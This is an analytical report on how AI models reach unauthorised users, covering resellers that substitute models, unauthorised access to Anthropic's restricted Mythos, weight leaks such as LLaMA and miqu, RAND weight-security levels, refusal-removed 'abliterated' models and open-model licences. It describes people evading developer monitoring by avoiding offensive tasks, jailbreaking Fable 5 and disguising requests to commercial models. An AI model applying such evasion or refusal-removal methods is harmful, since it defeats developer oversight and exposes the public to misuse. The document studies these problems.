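The 45.83% figure is a share of endpoints, not of calls, and CISPA tested only three services. The security company SOCRadar claimed more than the audit can support when it wrote that CISPA had tested 17 services and that substitution happens in nearly half of all calls across them. Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that their measurements do not extend to the other 14. They have also softened their conclusion. In the first version of the paper they called the results "direct evidence of deception", but in the revised version they call them evidence consistent with substitution in some of the endpoints.

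The eleven failures are also very different from one another:

| Model advertised | Service | Closest match | How the match compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B | Small open-weight model from another developer |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B | Small open-weight model from another developer |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma 2 9B | Small open-weight model from another developer |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o | Larger model from the same family |
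| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 | Larger model, at five times the official price |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A and E | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Newer model, at a higher official price |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek V3-0324 | Older version from the same family |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat | Same price per token, without the extended reasoning |

Only four of the eleven matched a model from another developer. The other seven matched closely related models from the same developer, and several of those cost more than the advertised model. Service E charged $0.29 per million output tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but what it served matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, for which Google charged $2.50. E would have lost money on every request if it had bought the newer model at full price. It may have had a cheap supply of the newer model and used it for both, or LLMmap may have confused the two. Replacing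 DeepSeek-Reasoner with DeepSeek-Chat makes more sense as a way to save money, because a model that reasons at length produces many more tokens.

Even the four matches with other developers' models are uncertain. The two supposed GPT-5 endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B scored only 2.22 to 7.78 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. A model with 9 billion parameters should have done far worse. The DeepSeek-Chat endpoint that matched Gemma 2 9B scored 72.0% on MedQA, against 73.2% for the official model. The two were both right or both wrong on 94% of the questions, nearly as many as for service E's DeepSeek-Chat endpoint, which LLMmap identified correctly. These three endpoints may have run capable models that were missing from the collection, or the advertised models with unusual settings. The strongest evidence of a cheap replacement is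 for service H's GPT-4o-mini, which resembled Qwen2.5-7B and also did much worse at mathematics than the official model.

The large drop on MedQA is even weaker evidence of substitution, because LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly at all three services. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites the drop to show that resellers may route requests to an inferior model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model but turned off or reduced its reasoning to save money. That would still shortchange the customer, but the drop alone doesn't establish it, and other explanations are possible. The three scores lie within one percentage point of each other, which suggests a common cause, such as a shared supplier or a setting that all three handled badly.

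Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between an endpoint's price and its loss of accuracy, though 24 endpoints are too few to rule one out. For most of the OpenAI and Google models, the three services charged between about 70% and 109% of the official price. Transfer stations that charge 14% of the official price or less have a stronger motive to substitute another model, but they may also have cheaper accounts. The audit cannot show which matters more.

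Some resellers probably substitute models, and customers often seem to get something other than the exact model they ordered, but nobody knows how common deliberate fraud is across the market. The audit also provides evidence that resellers can deliver the correct model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable Google model in the test, matched its stored signature at all three services.

### Restricted models and safety research

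A reseller's listing of a restricted model is therefore weak evidence that the reseller has it. This applies to the reported listings of Claude Mythos, which would be hard to check with the usual tests. LLMmap needs a stored signature of the model, and Model Equality Testing needs answers from the official model. Only the developer and its approved users can collect either. An outside investigator could still expose a false listing by showing that the reseller's answers closely match those of a public model.

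Mythos 5 is harder to verify because it differs from the public Fable 5 only in its safeguards. A signature might not tell the two apart, and a seller could offer Fable under the Mythos name. An investigator would have to check whether the endpoint itself answers the questions that Anthropic reroutes for Fable users. Anthropic is best placed to investigate because it could buy access from the reseller, send a distinctive request and look for it in its own records. If the request appears, the records would also show which account the reseller was using.

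Substitution can also distort outside safety research, because scientists in countries that developers do not serve may test a model through a reseller and publish the results under the model's official name. If the reseller's version refuses more harmful requests than the original, the results could make a wider release look safer than it is. If it refuses fewer, the results could lead a developer or regulator to delay a release over a fault that the real model does not have. The 187 papers show that researchers use these services regularly, but Zhang and colleagues did not rerun the experiments, so nobody knows how many of the results are wrong.

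Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to use the official API wherever they can. Researchers in countries without access could have a co-author abroad run the tests, or the developer could sponsor access for the project. Those who still use a reseller should test the endpoint before they begin, repeat the checks daily or every few thousand requests, and publish the server's address and the raw answers. Readers could then look for signs that the reseller had substituted another model, even after it has closed.

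## How do restricted models and leaked weights reach outsiders?

Transfer stations mostly sell models that the developer already offers to the public in other countries. Outsiders usually need help from someone with access to reach a model that the developer is still holding back. An approved user can deliberately or carelessly share a login, and a company or researcher that has received the weights can pass them on. Without that help, outsiders have to steal the weights from the developer or from a partner that hosts the model.

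### The Mythos Preview case

A handful of people in a private online forum started using Anthropic's Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day the company announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this two weeks later, citing documents and one person who asked not to be named for fear of reprisals. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The group's members use a Discord channel to collect information about unreleased AI models.

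The group that gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos model used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group worked out where the model was with the help of details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup. Guessing the web address helped, but it would probably have been useless without the contractor's credentials. Some headlines nonetheless attributed the whole incident to a lucky guess.

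The group used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, according to The Decoder. The members told Bloomberg they were curious, but SiliconANGLE reports that they also avoided offensive tasks so that Anthropic would not notice them. If so, the tactic seems to have worked, since the group still had access when Bloomberg published its report, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Monitoring that looks for cyberattacks will tend to miss people who don't attempt any, including those who only want to study the model.

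Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. Anthropic did not quite confirm the access, but the live demonstration makes the basic claim credible. Bloomberg's source also said the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, but the published accounts give less support for that claim.

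David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. An example with invented figures shows how even a very small risk per person adds up across a large programme. Suppose that 50 organisations each give 100 people access, and that each person independently has a one in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in. The probability of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.9999^5,000, or about 39%. With 200 organisations, roughly the number in Project Glasswing after its June expansion, it rises to about 86%. In this case the login came from an evaluation contractor, so a developer has to trust more people than its list of partners suggests.

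Lindner also concluded that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. A security officer can reasonably plan for that, but the Discord case is not evidence that China got in.

### Did a China-linked group get into Mythos?

On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone. The next day, Albergotti (2026) reported in Semafor, in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. He attributed this to one unnamed person and wrote that it was unclear which organisation was involved, how it had got in and how the White House had found out.

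Fortune (2026) gave a different version of Semafor's report, in which the government suspected that a China-linked group had used a jailbreak, a way of bypassing a model's safeguards, that Amazon had discovered. The jailbreak worked on Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public on 9 June. A Chinese group could have tried it through an ordinary Fable account, perhaps one belonging to a transfer station, without access to the restricted programme. That would be a failure of Fable's safeguards, whereas unauthorised use of Mythos would be a failure of the staged release. The two failures are easy to confuse because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits ‘partly’ due to suspicions over Chinese access* (2026), for example, says Amazon's researchers jailbroke Mythos 5.

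Public statements from both sides give the claim little support. An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export order. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a way around the safeguards. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, also gave the jailbreak as the reason for the order. The claim could still be true, because the government could have had intelligence that it did not share with the company.

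The suspicion may have come from a dispute about the Korean carrier SK Telecom, which was among the roughly 150 organisations that joined Project Glasswing in early June. Soon afterwards, the White House asked Anthropic to end the carrier's access because of alleged ties to China, and Anthropic did so at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, which relayed a report by Wired.

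SK Telecom's publicly known ties to China are limited. It earned about $1.9 million there in 2024 and employed seven people in the country. It bought into the state-owned carrier China Unicom in 2006 and sold its stake of about 6.6% three years later, but it still has an investment worth roughly $17 million in their joint venture. Its parent, SK Group, has much larger Chinese interests in semiconductors and energy. The group's chipmaker, SK hynix, received access to Mythos in the same expansion. SK Telecom told a Korean newspaper that it had no ties to China and that the anonymous claims lacked verified facts.

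The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* describes the carrier's access and the Fable jailbreak as the two events that led the White House to lose confidence in Anthropic. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*, citing the Washington Post, gives a similar account without naming the carrier. If Semafor's source was referring to SK Telecom, the "China-linked group" was a customer Anthropic had approved, and there was no break-in. But none of these articles identifies the group as SK Telecom, so the connection is only a plausible guess. The claim that a Chinese group got into Mythos remains unconfirmed.

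### Have resellers sold restricted Anthropic models?

Social media posts in June showed a reseller listing Mythos. Separately, Cyber Security News' *Anthropic’s Claude Oceanus-v1-p Opens to Red Team Testing* reports that the name "claude-oceanus-v1-p" began to circulate on 3 June. It apparently refers to an unreleased model that people took to be a successor to Mythos. The article says the name had appeared in the Claude Console, where Anthropic's customers manage their API use, and in unauthorised proxy services. It also says that outside testers got access to the model on 3 June.

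VPNCentral's *Rumored Claude Oceanus Model Sparks Red-Team Leak Questions* reviewed these claims and found that Anthropic had not announced a model called Oceanus or confirmed that anyone had resold it. Cyber Security News had also reported that resellers charged a premium for the model and that Anthropic had paused the wider test. VPNCentral, itself a minor site, treats both details as allegations.

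Neither listing proves that a customer could reach the model. The name Mythos had been public since 26 March, when Fortune (2026) reported on draft documents that Anthropic had left in an unsecured data store. From then on, any reseller could advertise Mythos without having seen it. A listing for Oceanus would be stronger evidence if it appeared before the name became public, because the seller would have had to learn the name from someone with inside access. Cyber Security News reports only that the console entry and the proxy listings had both appeared by 3 June, so a reseller could have copied the name after someone posted it online. A high price doesn't prove access either, because a fraudulent seller could also charge one.

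The Discord case makes resale of a restricted model plausible, because someone with the same credentials could have charged others to use them. But there is no confirmed case of anyone reselling access to Mythos.

### NovelAI: theft

Between 2022 and 2024, outsiders obtained the weights of several models that their developers had kept private or given only to selected users. The clearest theft was at NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories with AI. In early October 2022, NovelAI launched an anime-style image generator, which it had built by further training Stable Diffusion. On 6 October, someone broke into the company's code repositories. NovelAI confirmed the breach, and the image models and source code were soon circulating as a torrent. People downloading a torrent also pass pieces of the file to one another, so there is no central server for the owner to shut down.

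NovelAI kept selling its service, but hobbyists could now use the models without subscribing. The developer of the most popular free program for running Stable Diffusion soon added support for features that the leaked models used. Hobbyists also merged the leaked weights with other models. Many later anime image models are widely believed to derive from NovelAI's, though their makers rarely documented which models they had merged.

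### Stable Diffusion 1.5: a partner publishes first

Two weeks later, Stability AI lost control of a release without a break-in. Researchers at the video-software company Runway and at LMU Munich had developed Stable Diffusion with computing power from Stability AI. Stability was holding back version 1.5. Its chief information officer, Daniel Jeffries, explained in *Why the Future of Open Source AI Is So Much Bigger Than Stable Diffusion 1.5* (2022) that regulators and the public had asked the company to pay more attention to safety before releasing another model.

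On 20 October Runway published the weights of version 1.5 on Hugging Face under its own name. Stability called the release a leak of its intellectual property and asked Hugging Face to take the weights down. Hugging Face marked the page as disputed and waited for a formal legal request. Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied on the page that there had been no breach, noting that Runway had helped create the model and that its licence was open. He also thanked Stability for donating the computing power. Stability soon withdrew its request.

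Calling version 1.5 a leak is misleading, because Runway had a copy and apparently the right to publish it. Stability's plan to delay the release depended on Runway, a partner that had not agreed to wait, or at least did not think it had.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 became one of the most popular starting points for modified image generators. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B, the collection of image links from which Stable Diffusion's developers had drawn their training data, included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. He recommended that websites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 where feasible, unless someone had added safety measures. In August 2024 Runway removed the model from its Hugging Face page without a public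 explanation, so it is unclear whether Thiel's findings prompted the removal. Programs that downloaded the model from Runway's page stopped working until their users pointed them to one of the many copies that already existed elsewhere, including on other Hugging Face pages.

### LLaMA: approved researchers and a torrent

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for the weights under a non-commercial licence, and Meta approved applicants case by case. One week later, a torrent with the weights appeared on the message board 4chan. Only approved applicants had been given the files, so one of them probably passed them on, although someone could also have stolen them from an applicant.

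Meta told The Verge that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that it still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. It sent takedown notices to sites that hosted the weights or tools for downloading them. The notices removed some of the easiest places to find LLaMA but could not affect the torrent or the files people had already saved. On 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that ran the smaller LLaMA models on an ordinary laptop. People Meta had never approved could therefore run the model at home within two weeks of its announcement.

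In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks before it distributed LLaMA. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial use, and anyone who accepted the terms could request the weights. The LLaMA leak may have made a restricted release seem pointless, but Meta also had commercial reasons for openness.

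### Mistral's "miqu"

In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face. Its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, which the French company Mistral offered only through its API, and people who tried it suspected a leak. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model. Mistral had made it by further training Meta's Llama 2 and had given the weights to a few customers so that it could start working with them quickly.

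The leaked files were quantised, meaning that each weight was stored with fewer bits. A quantised model takes up less space and runs on cheaper hardware, but its answers are slightly worse. Mistral had also hidden an identifying watermark in the copy. Mensch suggested on the upload page that the user consider crediting Mistral, rather than demanding that Hugging Face remove the files. Hobbyists converted the weights back to a format suitable for further changes and merged them with other models.

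Mistral's lenient response makes sense for an old model that it had already shared with several customers. A developer withholding a model because of its hacking abilities would have much more to lose from a leak, but no better way to recover the copies.

### Why access can be cut off and copies cannot

A closed model runs only on servers that the developer or its partner controls, so requests from an account fail once the developer closes it. Anthropic could therefore cut off SK Telecom immediately and switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every customer on the day the government's order arrived. Canceling the contractor's credentials or closing the vendor's connection would have been enough to stop the Discord group.

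Closing an account stops the harm from growing, but the developer has to know which account to close, and users keep the answers they already got. If the Discord group had used Mythos to find a flaw in a web browser, its members would still have known about the flaw after losing access.

Someone who receives a copy of a model's weights can run the model and copy it for others without further contact with the developer. The largest LLaMA model has 65 billion parameters. At two bytes each, that makes a file of about 130 gigabytes, which takes around three hours to download at 100 megabits per second. A court order or takedown notice can reach a website or a company that identifies itself, but it can't remove a copy from a disk whose owner the developer cannot find.

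Someone with a copy of a model's weights still needs enough computing power to run it, and the largest closed models probably need expensive servers. The holder also gets no updates from the developer. A foreign intelligence service or a well-funded company could afford the servers, so these limits protect more against hobbyists than against the thieves developers fear most.

### How well do developers protect their weights?

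The March 2026 lapse at Anthropic exposed documents about Mythos, not the model's weights. If someone stole a leading developer's weights, the public might not learn of it for a long time, if ever. A thief who took them for private use would have no reason to announce it, and the developer might not notice. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the company's technology from employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, who learned of the breach only when the New York Times reported it in July 2024.

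RAND, an American research organisation, published the best-known standard for protecting weights in 2024. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues identify 38 ways of attacking a developer to obtain them, from bribing employees to tampering with hardware. They then define five security levels by the strongest attackers that a developer could probably stop:

| Security level | Attackers the developer can probably stop | Resources assumed for one operation |
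|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

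The levels are cumulative. To move up, a developer has to keep the weights on fewer machines, give fewer people access to them, and have outside specialists try to steal them. For the higher levels, RAND also recommends confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps the weights encrypted even while the model is running. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought developers would need at least five years, and help from national security agencies, to reach level 5.

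Anthropic made one of the more specific public claims about weight security in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which it published with Claude Opus 4. It said it had more than 100 security controls in place and aimed to protect its weights from criminal groups, corporate spies and most other attackers. It did not claim to stop sophisticated insiders or state agencies that target Anthropic specifically. Its aim is close to RAND's level 3 but falls short because that level includes insiders.

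One of Anthropic's controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights took up one terabyte, a thief could copy them over a connection of one gigabit per second in a little over two hours. If the developer allowed only one megabyte per second to leave, copying would take more than 11 days, which would give the security team far more time to notice. The method works because the weights are much larger than a model's ordinary answers.

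The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* referred to RAND's levels. It recommended higher levels for models with more dangerous abilities, and reserved level 4 for models that could automate AI research. These recommendations were for developers in general and do not establish which level Google had reached. Anthropic's description of its own controls is not an independent test.

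If these claims are accurate, a criminal group would find it hard to steal the weights from Anthropic, but a determined state might well succeed. A developer's own security also covers only some of the ways models have reached outsiders. Mistral's model leaked through a customer that legitimately held the weights, which no protection on Mistral's own servers could have prevented. The Discord group used Mythos through a contractor's credentials, without needing the weights.

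## Who modifies and redistributes open models, and do licence terms hold?

Developers of open-weight models publish the kind of files that Anthropic and OpenAI try to protect, but some still release their models in stages. According to Graham and Xu in *Kimi's Tightrope*, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI offered its Kimi K3 model only on its own servers from 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. That day, Willison (2026) noted that the routing service OpenRouter already listed K3 from seven providers, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Moonshot could no longer decide who used K3, but it could still set licence conditions, which it used to seek payment from companies that sell access to the model.

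### From the developer to a paid service

Many people and companies can handle an open-weight model before anyone pays to use it. The developer usually puts the weights on Hugging Face with a licence and a model card, a page that describes the model's training, tests and limits. Downloads are free, but the developer hopes to attract investors and customers for its own hosted version, and Hugging Face sells computing power and paid accounts.

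Licence information can be missing even from a developer's original release, so people who copy the files can't pass it on. Common open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people do almost anything with a work as long as they keep the licence text and copyright notices with it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 462 items that major organisations had published on Hugging Face under such licences. Only 7 (1.5%) included both the licence text and a copyright notice. None of Google's 116 items or Meta's 133 did.

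Next, a company or hobbyist fine-tunes the model, perhaps to answer questions about Brazilian tax law. They can change all the weights or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of numbers that represent the changes. If one layer has a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million, a LoRA could represent the changes to it with two narrow grids, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. Multiplying the two produces a grid of the original size, which is added to the original weights, but together they contain only about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. The resulting file is easy to share, though users also need the base model to run it.

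Someone who fine-tunes a model may not describe the training data they added, and the developer's safety tests may no longer predict how the model behaves. Licence conditions on the training data can also be lost. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the licences of datasets with those of the models trained on them. When a dataset had a non-commercial licence, the model had one too only 20.7% of the time.

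Another hobbyist may then merge the fine-tuned model with a second model built on the same base. The simplest method averages each pair of corresponding weights, so 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.5. Merging needs no further training and can combine some of both models' abilities. The merged model is subject to both parents' licences, but its maker may name only one parent. If the other parent's licence forbids commercial use, a company could sell the merged model without knowing about the ban. Leaked weights can spread unnoticed in the same way, as NovelAI's apparently did.

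Finally, a company runs the merged model on a server, builds an app around it and charges a subscription. Most of the revenue goes to this company and whoever rents it computers, while the people who made the earlier versions may get nothing. Customers may see only the app's name. Casper and colleagues point out that long supply chains make it harder to establish who is responsible for harm, and that any participant could introduce harmful behaviour. But a company that runs the model on a server can block requests, and a court or regulator can find that company.

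### What do fine-tuning brokers sell?

Fine-tuning brokers are middlemen who commission, host or sell modified models. The most conventional ones sell training as a service, where the customer supplies the data and pays for computing time. They often host the finished model too. Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, provided both training and hosting to Cursor, which makes a popular AI code editor.

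Other brokers run marketplaces for LoRAs and similar add-ons. Civitai, the best-known site for sharing image models, lets users tip uploaders in Buzz, a currency that costs $5 for 5,000 units. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that models designed to depict real people had received almost 1.5 million Buzz in tips, or about $1,500. Few uploaders can have made much from tips, though some may have earned more through other sites.

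Customers can also commission a model. In November 2023, Civitai introduced bounties, which let users offer Buzz to anyone who would make the model they described. The news site 404 Media soon found bounties for models of real people, including at least one who was not a public figure. Businesses also commission models for ordinary purposes, usually under private contracts, so nobody knows how many they commission.

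In a hosted service, the customer never handles the weights. Hugging Face, for example, hosts apps called Spaces that let people use a model in their web browser. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics studied widely used Spaces and created some of its own. It classified 73% of the requests it monitored as sexual, and 83% of those, or about 61% of all monitored requests, were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. These figures are not estimates for Hugging Face as a whole, since most of its models do not make images. Hugging Face runs Spaces on its own servers, so it could require safeguards, but AI Forensics found evidence of safeguards in just 3% of the Spaces it audited.

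Most modified models have legitimate uses. Companies adapt open models to their own documents and can run them without sending confidential data to anyone else. Artists train image models on a particular style. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model, let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Even a model that no longer refuses requests can help a novelist write a crime scene or a moderator generate examples of hate speech to test a filter.

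### How many modified models are there?

Hawkins and colleagues counted models designed to depict real people by using Civitai's API to find every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". By December 2024 there were 34,439, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Tips averaged about 4 cents per model. About 2,800 accounts had uploaded the models, including one that uploaded 975. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted individual women. Some of the people depicted were barely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

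The researchers relied on tags, names and descriptions, and did not generate images for ethical reasons. They probably missed models without the tag and those shared privately. Download counts are a poor measure of harm because a person may download many models without using them, or make thousands of images with just one.

Hawkins and colleagues also labelled 15,349 variants of two popular image-model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, after removing variants with few downloads and, on Civitai, everything except LoRAs. About 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants were meant to depict real people. Because the sample was filtered, these percentages can't be generalised to all modified image models.

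Civitai's rules at the time forbade sexual or suggestive portrayals of real people but did not clearly forbid models that could produce them, so an uploader could comply by choosing innocent sample images. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models of real people altogether. Two months later, 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face. The payment companies brought about a ban that the base models' licences had not, but they could not stop people from uploading saved copies elsewhere.

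Counts of text models without refusals vary with the counting method. In May 2026 the American public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 "abliterated" models, a label for one kind of model with its refusals removed, up from about 600 in 2024. The 6,000 figure seems to come from Hugging Face's own listings. People sometimes attribute both figures to NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, but WYSU clearly credits NCITE only with finding that abliterated models outnumber those whose makers removed the safeguards by other methods.

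*Uncensored AI in the Wild* covers 8,608 repositories of safety-modified models collected from Hugging Face. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) gives a larger figure, over 11,000. Its researchers started with a small set of known uncensored models, mapped how models on Hugging Face descend from one another and which datasets they share, and trained a program to find other uncensored models from these connections. This method can find models that are not labelled as uncensored, but it can also misclassify some.

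None of these figures is a count of distinct, working models. Uploaders often publish several compressed copies of the same model, and each may have its own page. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point cautions that removing refusals can also make a model perform worse. Hugging Face hosted more than 1.6 million models in April 2025, so even 6,000 would be less than 0.4% of them. The rise from 600 to 6,000 is still good evidence that supply has grown quickly.

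It is harder to measure how many people pay for such models. In *Malla* (2024), Zilong Lin and colleagues at Indiana University studied 212 malicious services offered in underground markets and elsewhere in 2023. The services relied on only eight language models. Some used open models without safeguards, while others sent disguised requests to commercial models, including OpenAI's. Buyers who thought they were getting a special criminal model were therefore sometimes paying for a public one. The study predates most of the models that criminals could download today.

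### What do open-model licences require?

Licences for open-weight models differ in what they forbid and which companies need further permission. The table compares one of Meta's licences with two of Moonshot's.

| Licence | Limits on use | Who needs a separate agreement? | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | Meta's policy bans military use, espionage and other listed purposes | Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model | Keep Meta's notice with any copy |
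| Kimi K2 (2025) | No list of banned uses | Nobody | Display the model's name if a product has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Obey applicable laws | Companies that host the model for others, if they and their affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months | Same thresholds as K2 |

A developer can enforce these conditions most effectively if it owns the copyright in the weights. Anyone who copies a copyrighted work without permission infringes the copyright, even if they never agreed to a contract. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source software licence can be copyright infringement. The owner can then ask a court to stop the copying.

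No court seems to have settled whether model weights qualify for copyright. American law protects only works with a human author. An appeals court confirmed this in 2025 when it ruled against copyright for an image that its owner said a machine had made alone. A developer's employees choose the training data and design the training process, but a program calculates each weight. Developers can argue that these choices amount to authorship, and their opponents can reply that choosing how to run a calculation does not make someone the author of the result. European law separately protects some databases, though it is doubtful that weights count as a database.

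Without copyright, the developer has to rely mainly on contract. A person who accepts Meta's terms before downloading Llama has probably made a contract with Meta, but someone who downloads the same file from a torrent may never have agreed to its terms. Trade-secret law offers little help once the developer has published the weights. Moonshot's K3 licence includes a copyright notice and expressly covers the weights, but a notice does not create a copyright.

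### Llama and the Chinese military

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military tool called ChatBIT on an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama. Six researchers from three institutions had described it in a paper that June. Two of the institutions were part of the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers had fine-tuned the model to gather and process intelligence and answer questions about military matters.

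Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy. It also argued that one outdated American model hardly mattered, given how much China was investing in AI. Meta may have been right on both points. The researchers had used only about 100,000 military dialogue records, a small amount of training data, and Reuters did not establish that anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

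The Llama 2 licence lets Meta end the agreement with a user who breaks it and require that user to delete the model. But Meta could not inspect the Chinese military's computers or switch the model off, and it announced no legal action. A few days after the report, Meta announced an exception to the ban on military use, letting American defence and national security agencies and their contractors use Llama. The exception gave permission to agencies that were likely to respect the licence, but it did not take the model away from Chinese researchers.

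### Do licence terms survive in software?

Licence problems arise more often from programmers who add a model to software without checking its terms than from military use. To find out how often programmers do this, Jewitt and colleagues searched GitHub for code that named any of 9,112 popular models on Hugging Face. They checked that the code ran the model and did not just mention it in a comment. They found 136,375 software projects that used 6,999 different models.

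The researchers then compared each model's licence with the licences in the software. By their rules, 128,568 of 362,424 pairs (35.5%) conflicted. In 84.9% of the conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence, often with limits on use, but the software had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of links from models with AI-specific licences led to software with the same type of licence. A company that later adopts the software may therefore never learn that the model's developer has forbidden, say, military use.

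The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how one interprets the licences. Jewitt and colleagues found conflicts in only 3.2% of the same links when they applied a table of rules from the European Commission, and in 1.1% when they used rules from an earlier academic study. The older rules were written for conventional software and don't cover many terms that appear in AI licences, so they probably undercount conflicts. But the new rules may overcount them, because under these rules AI licences require the software to include the model's original terms, even if the programmer's own code has a different licence.

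That requirement makes sense if a project contains a copy of the model. But many programs contain only the model's name and download the weights from Hugging Face when someone runs them. The programmer's permissive licence may then apply only to the code, while the model keeps its own terms. The 35.5% figure is therefore good evidence that software projects rarely repeat the terms of AI licences, but weaker evidence that more than a third of these uses are illegal.

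Jewitt and colleagues present LicenseRec, a prototype program that suggests compatible licences. It found at least one for 86.4% of the licence conflicts between models and software. The rest would require a different model. The program can help programmers who want to comply, but it doesn't help model developers enforce their terms against those who don't.

### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 Cursor launched Composer 2, a coding model, without mentioning that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A programmer called Fynn discovered this within hours, according to VentureBeat. He routed Cursor's requests through a program on his own computer and found a model name that included "kimi-k2p5". Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and quickly did so again.

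Cursor confirmed the origin the same day, and one of its founders, Aman Sanger, called the omission a mistake. The company had trained K2.5 further on a large collection of code, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Cursor said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used to make Composer 2, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). On Cursor's own test, Composer 2 scored 61.3, against 44.2 for its predecessor.

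Some people accused Cursor of breaking Moonshot AI's licence for its K2 models, which required large businesses to display the model's name prominently, including on products that used a modified version. Cursor seems to have been large enough for this requirement to apply. In November 2025 it had announced annualised revenue of more than $1 billion, or over $80 million a month, about four times the licence's revenue threshold.

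But Cursor may not have relied on the public licence alone. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access through Fireworks as part of "an authorized commercial partnership". Neither company said whether this arrangement waived the display rule. If it did, Cursor did not break the licence, though it was less open with its customers than they might have liked. Otherwise, Moonshot chose not to complain in public.

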